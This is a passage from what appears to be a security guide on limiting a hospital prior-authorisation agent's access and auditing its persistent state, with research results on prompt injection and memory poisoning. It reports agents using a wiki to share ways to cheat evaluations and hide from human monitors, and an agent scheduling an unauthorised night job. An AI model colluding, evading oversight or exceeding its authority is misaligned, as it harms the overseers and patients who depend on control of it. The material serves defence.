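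The EHR can then apply the hospital's own rules, such as a block on psychiatric notes. These rules can mislead an agent, because a search may succeed but leave out restricted records. An agent that finds no physiotherapy letter might tell the insurer that no treatment took place, when the letter was in a folder it couldn't see. HL7 allows, but doesn't require, the EHR to give notice that it has withheld something. The hospital should switch on these notices if its EHR offers them, and include a hidden letter in its tests.

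A chart can also contain a link to a record on another organisation's server. HL7 warns programs not to blindly follow such links and send their access token along, since whoever runs the other server could steal it. The program should ignore the link or request separate access to that server.

### What a scope permits

A SMART scope has three parts: whose data, which type of record and which operations. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for the operations create, read, update, delete and search. One record type is "Observation", FHIR's name for laboratory results, vital signs and similar measurements.

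| Scope | What the agent can do | Charts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs`, filtered to the laboratory category | Read and search laboratory results | 1 |
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Read and search all observations | 1 |
| `system/Observation.rs` | The same, for every patient that the agent's registration covers | Up to 500,000 |
| `system/*.rs` | Read and search every type of record | Up to 500,000 |
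| `system/*.cruds` | Create, read, update, delete and search everything | Up to 500,000 |

The first part of the scope matters most for this agent. With a `patient/` scope, the EHR identifies the patient when a person opens the app from a chart or selects a patient. Nobody does either in Backend Services, so its tokens normally carry `system/` scopes, and using `patient/` scopes requires a separate arrangement between the hospital and the EHR supplier. A hospital could follow the standard exactly and still give its overnight agent access to 500,000 charts through tokens that each last five minutes.

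The EHR supplier may be able to restrict the agent's account to patients with an open request. If not, a clerk can open each chart and start the agent from there, which limits the agent's token to that patient. At ten seconds each, 300 starts a day take 50 minutes of a clerk's time, which is worthwhile if the hospital has no other way to limit the agent to one chart.

According to HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the asterisk in a wildcard scope covers every type of record the server offers now and any it adds later, so an agent with that scope could gain access to genetic data after an upgrade. In an example from Health Samurai, which makes FHIR software, a single wildcard request returns read access to 19 types of record. The prior-authorisation agent probably needs about six, including orders, insurance coverage, diagnoses and documents.

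Even a carefully chosen scope can permit more than the task requires. In HL7's example, the scope that lets an app add blood pressure readings also lets it add any other observation. A filtered scope can also be too broad. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, explains that a filtered scope returns every record in the chosen category, even those that also belong to another. If the hospital filtered documents this way, an agent limited to rehabilitation documents could read a letter filed under both "rehabilitation" and "psychiatry".

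### Whose identity the agent uses

The hospital could let the agent log in as a clinician, share an account with other software, use its own identity or act on a named person's behalf.

| Identity | Effect on permission | What the audit trail records |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician's borrowed login | The agent can do everything the clinician can, including sign orders | The clinician, whoever acted |
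| A shared service account | The agent gets the combined access of every program that uses the account | The account, but not which program used it |
| A separate agent identity | The hospital can limit or revoke this agent's access alone | The agent, but not the person it worked for |
| Delegated access that names both | The agent can do only what both it and the person may do | The agent and the person |

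An agent can start work immediately with a clinician's login, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article by the US standards agency, says that people giving agents their own credentials has quickly become common. But the EHR then can't tell the agent from the clinician, so if the agent attaches the wrong chart, the log will show that the clinician did it. Oracle's *Authorization Framework*, which documents access to the company's health record software, says that an organisation can't restrict an app separately when the app holds the user's own credentials.

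Using a shared service account keeps a person from being blamed for the agent's actions, but the account's permissions tend to grow. Suppose a laboratory interface needs to read results, a scheduling program needs to change appointments and the agent needs to read documents. If they share an account, each program can do all three tasks. Changing the password would interrupt all three programs, so the IT team has a reason to put it off.

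A separate identity solves both problems but creates a subtler one, known as the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks or persuades an agent with broader access than theirs into acting for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. In a hospital, a clerk who isn't allowed to read psychiatric notes could ask the agent to attach them to a form and read them there.

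Delegated access prevents this if the EHR applies the clerk's limits as well as the agent's. SMART's user-facing route works this way, because people can't delegate more rights than they have. The hospital still has to keep the scopes narrow, because a doctor may be able to open almost any chart. An agent with the doctor's full delegated rights is nearly as dangerous as one with the doctor's password, although its actions are logged better.

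Delegated access can also continue when the user is no longer aware of it. The `offline_access` scope lets an app keep obtaining new tokens after the user's session ends, while `online_access` lets it do so only during the session. If a doctor clicks "allow" once in March under `offline_access`, searches in October may still be logged under that doctor's name without the doctor knowing about them. For work in the queue, a more accurate log would record the agent, the order that started the job and the manager who authorised the agent to run. The nurse's name should then appear on the approval to send.

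### The rules from the health sector and the cyber agencies

Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It covers many of the same topics as the Health Sector Coordinating Council's rules on non-human identities, and goes further on cryptography and on checking each call. The last column of this table is a suggestion for the hypothetical hospital.

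| Subject | Health Sector Coordinating Council | Joint agency guide | Prior-authorisation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every service account, key, token and certificate | Keep a trusted registry, compare it with the agents actually running and refuse any that it lacks | A weekly script compares the register with the EHR's list of connected software |
| Short-lived credentials | Issue them when needed, where technically feasible | Use credentials that expire with the job; require fresh proof of identity before each privileged call | One token per request, lasting five minutes |
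| Rotation | Replace credentials automatically on a schedule; revoke them when the agent retires | Replace static, long-lived secrets | A new key pair every 90 days, and at once after a suspected leak |
| Attribution | Record both the agent and the person who authorised its operation | Record who granted each delegation | Agent, order number, manager and approving nurse |
| Widening its own access | The agent can't change its permissions or create credentials | The agent can't change its privileges or delegate them without approval | No administrative rights, and no tool that can request them |

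Suppliers can interpret the words "where technically feasible" loosely. A supplier may say that short-lived credentials aren't feasible when it means that nobody has built them yet. The hospital should ask for the reason in writing, along with a date by which the supplier will provide them.

An agent may also be able to gain new permissions without touching its own settings, for example by opening an IT help desk ticket where an automated system approves routine access requests. Someone should trace the route that an access request takes and make sure that it ends with a person who knows that an agent sent it.

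ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies also recommend a central service that checks identity and permission on every call. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can use account functions that should have needed a fresh check. If a doctor cancelled the scan at 10:05, a check on every call would block the prior-authorisation agent's access to the chart from then on, but a check made only at start-up could leave the chart open to it all day.

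The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which the hospital will find much harder to follow. Taken literally, this advice rules out the hospital's agent, because patient data are sensitive. The Health Sector Coordinating Council instead allows agents to handle patient data under stricter controls. A hospital can reasonably follow the council, since delays from prior authorisation also harm patients, but it would be departing from the advice of six national agencies. The committee should record its reasons for doing so. The agencies' warning against broad access to sensitive data is a good reason to wait until the hospital can limit the agent's access to patients with open requests.

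### What NIST has and hasn't settled

NIST has not yet published a practical guide to agent identity. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments on a possible project. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask how to tie an agent's identity to a person's approval, and whether a user may see what an agent has combined from several sources. The last question matters in a hospital because a drug name and a clinic appointment may together reveal a diagnosis that neither would reveal alone.

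Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE summarizes the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still accepting more. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) NCCoE plans to produce a guide with worked examples on commercial products. It is considering office work, security and software development for the first examples, and the initial project won't cover outside agents from untrusted sources. A hospital may therefore have to adapt the guide to health records, and it won't get much help with other people's agents that use its patient portal.

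NIST argues that organisations needn't wait, because existing standards already support short-lived access tokens with narrow permissions. It also warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still look for forgotten credentials and use them. In the purchasing example, Supplier A's agent found and used a clerk's saved password. Limiting the agent's own account achieves little if it can read folders that contain other people's passwords.

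### How many records a stolen credential exposes

The number of charts that a thief can copy has two upper limits. One is the number of charts that the credential can open. The other is the speed at which the EHR releases them, multiplied by the time for which the credential works. The smaller of the two applies:

charts exposed ≤ the smaller of (charts within reach) and (charts per minute × minutes)

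A system-wide credential with no time limit exposes all 500,000 charts. A five-minute token on an account that can open ten charts a minute exposes at most 50, or 0.01% of the total.

| Stolen credential | Speed limit | Works for | Charts exposed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-wide password or key | None | Until someone revokes it | 500,000 |
| System-wide token | None; the thief copies 100 charts a second | 5 minutes | 30,000 |
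| System-wide token | 10 charts a minute | 1 hour | 600 |
| System-wide token | 10 charts a minute | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Token for one patient | Any | 5 minutes | 1 |

Both limits are necessary. Without a speed limit, five minutes is long enough to copy 30,000 charts. The token's lifetime also needs checking, because products differ. In an example from Medplum, another maker of FHIR software, the server issues a token that lasts one hour, 12 times HL7's recommended maximum.

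A limit of ten charts a minute is higher than this agent usually needs. If it handles 300 requests over an eight-hour day, it opens a new chart less than once a minute on average. A limit of two a minute would cut the exposure to ten charts in five minutes, and the agent would take half an hour to open the charts for a backlog of 60 requests on a Monday morning. The EHR should apply the limit to the agent as a whole. If it applies a limit of ten a minute to each token separately, a thief with 20 tokens could copy 1,000 charts in five minutes.

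The figure of 50 applies only if the thief has just the token. Someone who steals the agent's private key can obtain a new token every five minutes. At ten charts a minute, that person could copy 14,400 charts a day and all 500,000 in about 35 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognise the entry to the Medicare portal, so the thief could plausibly copy every chart before being detected. The hospital can keep the private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs statements with the key without releasing it. An intruder on the agent's machine could still request signatures but couldn't copy the key.

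SMART's tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a key, so a stolen token can't be used without the key. NIST recommends the extension against many kinds of token theft, but the EHR has to support it.

A five-minute token lifetime and a rate limit do little against prompt injection. An attacker who controls the agent through instructions in a fax doesn't need to steal a token, because the agent's program keeps requesting valid ones. The short lifetime therefore has no effect, and the rate limit only slows the agent down. Limiting each token to one patient is much more useful, because an attempt to fetch someone else's chart will fail even if the agent obeys the attacker.

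### Where least access is difficult

Older systems often have coarse permissions. A laboratory system from 2009 might offer only "read everything" and "administrator". The first version of SMART had a single `write` permission that covered creating, updating and deleting. If the hospital's EHR supports only that version, an agent that has to add a status note may also be able to delete records, which the authority table forbids. The hospital could instead have the agent draft the note and a clerk enter it.

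The hospital can let the agent read laboratory results without connecting it to the old system. Each hour, a program could copy the results of patients with open requests into a small separate store, and the agent would read only from that store. The copies could be up to an hour out of date, which is acceptable for an insurance form but might not be for an agent that advises on drug doses. The program also has to delete each patient's results when the request closes, or the store will gradually become a second health record with weaker protection.

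Agents that call other agents can undo careful limits. If a form-filling agent asks a records agent for a document, the records agent should not use its own, broader permissions to answer. It should act on a token that the first agent passes on, with the same rights or fewer. The joint guide recommends that every delegation should have an expiry time and that the system should record the whole chain of grants. For a scan request, the chain might look like this:

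| Step | Holder | Rights | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinating agent | Read one patient's chart and draft a form | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Reading agent | Read that patient's outside letters | 2 minutes |
| 3 | Text-recognition tool | Read one letter | 30 seconds |

Each holder can pass on less access than it received, but never more. A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens would carry this information from step to step, though NIST describes the work as still developing. Until products support it, a hospital can reduce the problem by letting fewer agents call one another.

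Emergencies create pressure to make exceptions to access limits. Many EHRs have a "break the glass" function that lets a clinician open a restricted chart by giving a reason, which privacy staff review later. An agent shouldn't have this function because it can produce a convincing reason for opening any chart, and an attacker could supply one through a successful prompt injection. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's requirement that a person approve access to records beyond the immediate clinical context should also apply in an emergency. The clinician can open the chart under their own name and, if the agent would help, start it from there with access to that patient's records for 15 minutes.

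If the authorisation server fails, every agent with five-minute tokens loses access within five minutes. That is the right result for an agent that handles insurance forms, which can wait or go to a clerk, but it could be dangerous for one that watches laboratory results for signs of sepsis. The hospital needs a manual substitute for the sepsis agent, or a spare authorisation server, before it shortens the life of that agent's tokens.

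Limiting an agent's access is hardest when nobody knows in advance what data the task needs. For most lower-back scans, insurers need an order, a diagnosis and proof of physiotherapy, but one may also ask about an operation from 2011. If the agent starts with access to everything that might be relevant, it has far more than it usually needs. If it must ask a person for every extra document, the person will soon approve requests without reading them. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals keep sending someone login prompts until the person accepts one.

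The hospital could let fixed rules handle the routine cases and save approvals for the unusual ones:

- The agent starts with the order, the insurance details and the coded diagnoses.
- If the insurer's criteria mention earlier treatment, ordinary software opens the relevant documents for the same patient without asking anyone.
- For psychiatric notes, or documents more than five years old, the agent asks a nurse. The request shows the insurer's exact question, taken from its form.
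- If the answer is in another patient's chart, the agent stops and a clerk takes over.

The last rule will sometimes block legitimate work, such as when a newborn's early records are in the mother's chart. But such cases are rare enough for clerks to handle, and an attacker could try to exploit an exception for "related patients". If a tenth of the 300 daily requests needed a nurse's permission, and each took two minutes, the nurse would spend an hour a day on them. The hospital should review the approvals after a month. If nurses have granted all 600 requests for old surgical records, the hospital can probably use a fixed rule to allow access to those records, so that nurses can concentrate on the other requests.

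### Brokers that hold the credentials

A credential broker is a program that sits between the agent and the EHR and holds the credentials. The agent requests "the physiotherapy letters for request 4127". The broker looks up the patient, checks that the request is still open, obtains a token, fetches the letters and passes on only those. As with the gateway that holds the model's key in the test environment, the agent never receives the token, so it can't leak it. It also can't specify a different patient, because the broker accepts only request numbers.

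A broker can therefore address several of the earlier difficulties. It can add finer limits to an old system that has only coarse ones, enforce the speed limit, and record the agent and the person together. In a proposal to NIST, a small firm called Project Navi described a similar arrangement for agents that write software, with an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a separate privileged program that carries out approved actions.

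The list of open requests must come from doctors' orders in the EHR. If the agent can add to the list, it can create a request for any patient and then get that patient's chart from the broker. The broker should also be ordinary software with no language model in it, so that it can't follow instructions written in a document.

Putting the credentials in one place makes that place worth attacking. For example, Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, held tokens that opened its customers' accounts in other services, though it wasn't a security broker. Attackers stole those tokens and used them to export large volumes of data from the customers' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The stolen tokens also opened a small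 number of Google email accounts, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*.

The customers' passwords and login checks gave little protection because the attackers had valid tokens. In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but it didn't tell them that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google's public warning came six days later. Until then, a customer that treated Salesloft's notice as routine maintenance might have left the tokens working.

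An attacker who takes over a hospital's broker can do whatever the broker can do for every agent it serves. Suppose it serves 12 agents and the EHR limits each of them to ten charts a minute. The attacker could copy 120 charts a minute and would have all 500,000 charts in just under three days. If only the broker enforces the limit, the attacker can remove it and finish much sooner. The EHR therefore needs its own limits on how fast each agent can retrieve charts and which patients it can reach, even though this duplicates the broker's work.

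The hospital can reduce the damage further by running separate brokers for agents that only read and agents that can write or send, and by keeping the signing keys in hardware. It should also find out who runs the broker. A supplier's broker may hold credentials for a hundred hospitals, which makes it a far more attractive target than one hospital's own. But a small hospital may not be able to run a broker securely, and a neglected broker is worse than a well-run shared service. A hospital that uses the supplier's broker should be able to cancel the broker's access from its own EHR without the supplier's help.

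If someone compromises the broker, the hospital should assume the attacker has every credential that has passed through it. After the Drift theft, Google advised customers to replace the credentials for every service they had connected to Drift, and to check those services for intruders. A hospital can do this quickly only if its register lists the credentials each broker holds. If it has 12 agents, each connected to four systems, there could be 48 credentials to replace.

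## Finding and clearing what an agent leaves behind

Replacing every credential shuts an intruder out, but it doesn't remove anything an agent has already written. A false note in the agent's memory can still affect its work after all 48 credentials have changed. The note is an example of persistent state, which is anything that outlasts an agent's session. Persistent state can collect in at least nine places, and each needs an owner who knows how to inspect it.

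| Place | Main risk | Owner | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | Another patient's details, or a false rule, affects later requests | The manager responsible for the agent | Export every entry with its date and source |
| Search indexes | Text from a deleted document still turns up | The team that runs the search | Compare the index with the list of current documents |
| Cached patient data | Copies build up with weaker protection than the chart | The EHR team | List copies by patient and age |
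| Files and saved procedures | A later session reads or runs them | IT operations | Compare file lists and contents |
| Tokens and open logins | Access continues after the work ends | The identity team | List live sessions in the EHR and on insurers' sites |
| Scheduled jobs | The agent acts when nobody expects it | IT operations | List jobs on the machine, in the cloud account and in the product itself |
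| Changed settings | A limit disappears | The owner of each system | Compare with a saved copy |
| The patient record | Staff treat an error as a fact | The health records department | Search the EHR's log for the agent's account |
| Outside services | Strangers can read the material, and the hospital can't delete it | The privacy officer | Check the service itself and the log of outgoing traffic |

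Small items count too, such as the test file OpenAI's agent wrote to the Medicare server. Saved procedures, which some products call skills, need particular care. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared planted content in session context, memory and reusable skills, and found skills the most vulnerable. A likely reason is that a saved procedure gives the agent steps to carry out, rather than only informing its next decision as a saved fact does.

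Switching off an agent's memory feature doesn't clear what it has left elsewhere. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed goals to later agents through shared files when the memory interface was disabled. Rebuilding the agent's machine may not be enough either. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that one common test set-up gives each run its own browser session but the same accounts and application database. The hospital's testers therefore have to reset the stand-in EHR as well as the machine, or notes from one run will still be there in the next.

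### Material on other people's systems

The hospital has the least control over outside services. In the Ontario case, the hospital still could not confirm, more than a year later, that Otter's recording of its physicians' meeting had been deleted (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, 2025).

A physician left the hospital in June 2023, but nobody removed him from the invitation to its online liver disease rounds. The invitation had gone to his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy, so it stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter, an AI transcription agent that could read that calendar. On 23 September it joined the rounds without notice, although he had stopped attending them himself (Scassa, *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*).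 The hospital found out only when Otter emailed its summary and a link to the transcript.

The hospital asked all 65 recipients to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office said that the hospital should have asked Otter directly, and recommended that it do so immediately in any similar case. The office also told the hospital to delete the email from those 12 recipients' hospital accounts and to follow up with anyone who had received it in a non-hospital account.

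After the breach, the hospital blocked Otter on its own network, but the block would probably not have kept this tool out. Two of the commissioner's other recommendations address the cause more directly. One is to check that departing staff lose their calendar invitations, which are easy to overlook because few people think of them as credentials. The other is to make the host admit each participant from a virtual lobby.

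Agents can also leave material for one another on outside websites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat in OpenAI's evaluations and hide their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to reach a backup page. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had used wiki sites in this way.

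Wiping every test machine between runs would not have removed the messages OpenAI's agents left. Nolan adds that in the Hugging Face case, agents used one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services for the same purpose. Internal services therefore need checking too. A hospital's agents could leave messages in a comment field on an insurer's form or in a supplier's help desk tickets. The prior-authorisation agent needs to write to only a few places, so the gateway can block it from posting anywhere else. Where it must write, someone has to check the site itself for messages and search for copies before treating a deletion as complete.

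### How one patient's details reach another

An agent can leak patient data through its memory without any attacker or malfunction. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant at a medical practice. It stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes because they seem relevant and includes them in its reply.

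The researchers had to separate the effect of memory from changes in the work. On a mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated over time even for an agent without memory, in part because the emails became more sensitive. The researchers froze copies of the memory at several points and ran the same requests against each copy, without letting the tests add to it. They also ran each request without memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if the agent succeeded without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry.

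Researchers tested eight memory designs in settings that included a simulated medical practice. Agents with memory did worse than agents without it, and the rate of failures caused by memory tended to rise as entries accumulated. The main tests used requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so we can't use the rates to predict how often a hospital's agent would leak. But the trend also appeared with randomly chosen requests, which suggests that passing a test in its first week is weak evidence that an agent would still pass in its sixth month.

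Some of the failures came from summaries. In one, the agent condensed two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range and then promised a third employee £20,000. A prior-authorisation agent could make the same mistake by summarising several patients' physiotherapy and then reporting six weeks of treatment for someone who had none.

People can also extract stored details on purpose. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records and keeps past questions as examples. An attacker who could only ask the agent questions recovered 50 of the 200 stored questions with 30 prompts. Even without the answer, a question such as "What dose of lithium is this patient taking?" reveals that the patient takes lithium.

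### Poisoned memory in health-record agents

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store a false or hostile entry that affects its later work. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known experiment on health records in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their agent wrote code to look up answers in a patient database. It saved every question with its own reasoning in a memory shared by all users, then retrieved the most similar entries as examples for new questions.

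The attacker was an ordinary user who could ask questions but not edit the memory. The attacker worded questions so that the agent saved examples in which it looked up one patient's data under another patient's number. With records from MIMIC-III, a research database of real hospital stays, the agent produced the false reasoning for 95.6% of the attacker's questions. It then repeated that reasoning in 57.0% of later questions about the affected patient. In a second database, eICU, the attacker tried to replace one drug with another, and the rate for later questions was 90.0%. Accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed, so a general accuracy check would have missed the attack.

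In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) objected that a hospital's agent would already have many correct entries in its memory. When they repeated the patient swap with GPT-4o-mini, six correct entries, two of them about the same patient, almost stopped it.

| Experiment | Attacker's aim | Correct material in memory | Later questions that followed the false entry |
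|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Swap patients | 25 innocent questions | 68.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | Swap patients | 100 innocent questions | 31.1% |
| Dong and colleagues | Swap drugs | 25 innocent questions | 95.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | Swap drugs | 100 innocent questions | 88.9% |
| Sunil and colleagues | Swap patients | None | 62% |
| Sunil and colleagues | Swap patients | Six entries; the agent retrieves three | 7% |
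| Sunil and colleagues | Swap patients | Six entries; the agent retrieves ten | 38% |

The objection is partly right. Correct entries crowd out false ones when they resemble the new question more closely, which explains the fall in patient swaps. But correct entries gave little protection against drug swaps, and Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients. A new patient has no earlier entries to crowd out a false one, however large the hospital's memory is.

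Defences that judge the text of an entry did poorly. Dong and colleagues asked a model to flag anything risky, and on MIMIC-III it caught 123 of 135 malicious questions but also flagged 34 of 50 innocent ones. Sunil and colleagues had a model give each candidate entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one the highest possible score.

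Checking the agent's actions worked much better. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), each memory entry has an owner, and a program refuses any call that relies on a patient number found only in another user's entries. The agent still drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of the affected user's questions, but none of it ran. The defence removed only 2.0% of the memories that ordinary questions would have retrieved, compared with 71.4% when each user had a separate memory. An ownership check alone would not catch a false entry that the agent made from a fax while working for the same user.

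### False entries that look like facts

An outsider can plant content in an agent's memory through ordinary messages. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent emails and calendar invitations to five kinds of office agent running on four models. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. A detector based on ChatGPT caught 85% of the messages containing commands but only 6% of those containing false facts or polite requests. Strict rules on what to save and a check on each retrieved entry together reduced average attack success to below 12% on three of the models and to 20% on the weakest.

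No text filter can reliably solve this problem, because it would need the correct facts to check entries against. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to a general test of agent memory until they made up 1.2% of the entries. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, and a filter that was good at finding injected instructions blocked none of the 360 false entries. Ranking entries by the trust level assigned to their source raised accuracy to 70% in one test. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the same ranking hid them all and accuracy fell to 4%.

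The physiotherapy letter is this kind of evidence. The hospital should leave such letters in the chart, where the agent can read them when needed and a nurse can check them, and should not let the agent copy their claims into memory.

How freely an agent saves and loads memories also matters. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents with the same underlying model. HERMES, which saves readily and loads its memory into every session, stored 67% of the planted entries, and 65% of the stored entries affected a later session. OpenClaw, which saves less and searches its memory only when it decides to, stored 34%, and 17% of the stored entries affected a later session. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier what makes its agent save a memory and when the agent reads that memory back.

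An agent may complete its task correctly while following a false memory entry. In *ZoneClaw* (2026), planted memories made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send hidden copies of emails to an attacker in 80% of trials when a user started the task and 60% when it ran on a schedule. Each condition had only 15 trials, but the agent also completed the user's task in every successful attack. Harmful entries can also arise without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) found that everyday conversations can leave unsafe defaults in an agent's long-term state. For example, a nurse who tells the agent to skip the second check on a busy Monday may not expect it to skip the check again on Thursday.

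### The before-and-after audit

To find what the agent has left behind, staff have to inspect the stores themselves. The audit has six steps:

1. **Record a baseline.** Start from a newly built agent, because a comparison can't reveal a bad entry that was already there. Export the memory, settings, live logins and scheduled jobs, and record a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the contents do.
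2. **Run the agent.** Use one test, or one working day.
3. **Compare every store.** A script on another machine does this through its own read-only account.
4. **Explain each difference.** Match it to an action in the log and a permission in the authority table. A change with no log entry is the most serious kind, because either the logging or the access control has a gap.
5. **Remove what is unauthorised.** Save a copy as evidence first, then look for further copies in indexes, summaries and backups.
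6. **Confirm the removal in a fresh session.** Give the agent a request that should bring out the old behaviour.

A fresh session is necessary because the effect may not appear until one starts. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that, without web search, false content affected later sessions in 18% to 76% of cases, depending on the prompt that told the agent to save its session.

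The confirmation test also needs enough runs to detect a bad entry that survived the cleaning. Before cleaning the memory, the team can run the request several times on an isolated copy that still contains the entry, to estimate how often it changes the result. If that proportion is r and the entry survives the cleaning, the chance that n runs will all look normal is (1 − r)^n. With r at 60%, five runs would all look normal only 1% of the time. With r at 17%, this would happen 39% of the time, and the team would need 17 runs to bring the chance below 5%. The team should also run the request with no memory at all, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did in their experiment, to check that the cleaned agent behaves in the same way.

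In the real EHR, staff change thousands of records a day, so comparing the whole system would mostly turn up changes the agent didn't make. The script can instead look at changes made by the agent's account and at the charts of patients with open requests. This would miss anything the agent did under a stolen login, which is one reason to keep a decoy chart in production.

### One day of the prior-authorisation agent

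Suppose the hospital audits a day of Supplier B's agent after the pilot has grown to the full 300 requests. The agent submits 279 with a nurse's approval and returns 21 to clerks. The product has a small memory for tips about insurers' forms. The script compares the stores' contents at 6 a.m. with their contents at 6 p.m. and matches the routine changes to the log, which leaves 40 items for a person to explain.

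| Place | Expected | Found | Explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | 279 status notes | 280 | The EHR timed out and the agent wrote one note twice | Records staff mark the second note as an error |
| Drafts | 300 | 303 | The same time-out | Mark three as withdrawn |
| Files | None | 14 text copies of faxed letters | The program restarted at 11:40, before its clean-up | Check that the originals are in the charts, then delete the copies |
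| Search index | No new entries | 14 | The product indexed those copies | Delete the entries and search for them again |
| Memory | No unapproved entries | A tip about one form's date format | True and useful | Move it to a list that staff maintain |
| Memory | No unapproved entries | A new address for an insurer | It came from a faxed letter | Isolate it, keep the letter and telephone the insurer |
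| Logins | None open | 1 | An insurer's site did not log the agent out | End the session |
| Scheduled jobs | None | 1, set for 2 a.m. | The agent planned to check for an insurer's reply | Delete it and switch off the feature |
| Settings | No change | No change | | |
| Insurers' sites | 279 requests | 279, and 4 unfinished forms | One site saves forms that fail at the last step | Delete them, or ask the insurer to |

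The 40 items have only seven causes, and the restart accounts for 28 of the items. At 20 minutes per cause, the review takes about two hours and 20 minutes. The hospital could run the script daily and do the full review weekly and after every update. Once the supplier has fixed the clean-up and the time-outs, far fewer items should need a person to review them.

The new address is the most worrying item, although it is a single line of text. Staff call the insurer on a number they already have, and the insurer says its address hasn't changed. The fixed list of recipients would have blocked anything the agent tried to send to the false address. Staff still check the 15 requests the agent sent to that insurer after saving the entry, because the same letter may have affected something else. They also search for other letters from the same sender.

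The scheduled job is harder to judge, because checking for a reply is sensible and a clerk might well do the same. But nobody had authorised the job, and it would have run at night, when no nurse was there to approve anything. If the hospital wants overnight checks, its own scheduler can start them, with a log entry and a named owner.

### Whether the agent needs a memory

The simplest way to avoid most of this work is to make the agent stateless, so that it carries nothing over from one request to the next. For prior authorisation, this wastes little time. If the agent forgets one insurer's date format and loses a minute on each of 25 requests a day, it wastes 25 minutes of computer time. Staff could recover most of that by maintaining a list of tips that the agent can read but not change. With five tips for each of a dozen insurers, the list would have 60 lines and no patient data, and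 one person could check it in an hour.

Other agents, such as those that follow a patient for weeks, would lose more without a memory. They need something like VitalTrace, an intensive-care system described in *Always-On Agents* (2026), which keeps a compact summary of each patient's condition and accepts only changes that fit set rules about how the body behaves. But more memory isn't always better. The same survey reports a benchmark on which a steady inflow of information made clinical agents worse at using what they had stored.

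If an agent must carry patient information from one session to the next, the chart is usually the best place for it because it already has access limits, a correction process and a log. After approval, the agent can write a short, labelled note in the chart and read it next time. This keeps one patient's details out of the agent's work on another, but it puts any error where clinicians will see it and may believe it. Each note should therefore name the agent and the document it relied on.

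A memory shared by a whole department is the hardest kind to justify. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. No method did well on all three of its measures, which were whether agents gave useful answers, withheld information from people who shouldn't have it and stopped revealing details after a deletion request.

### What to delete and what to keep

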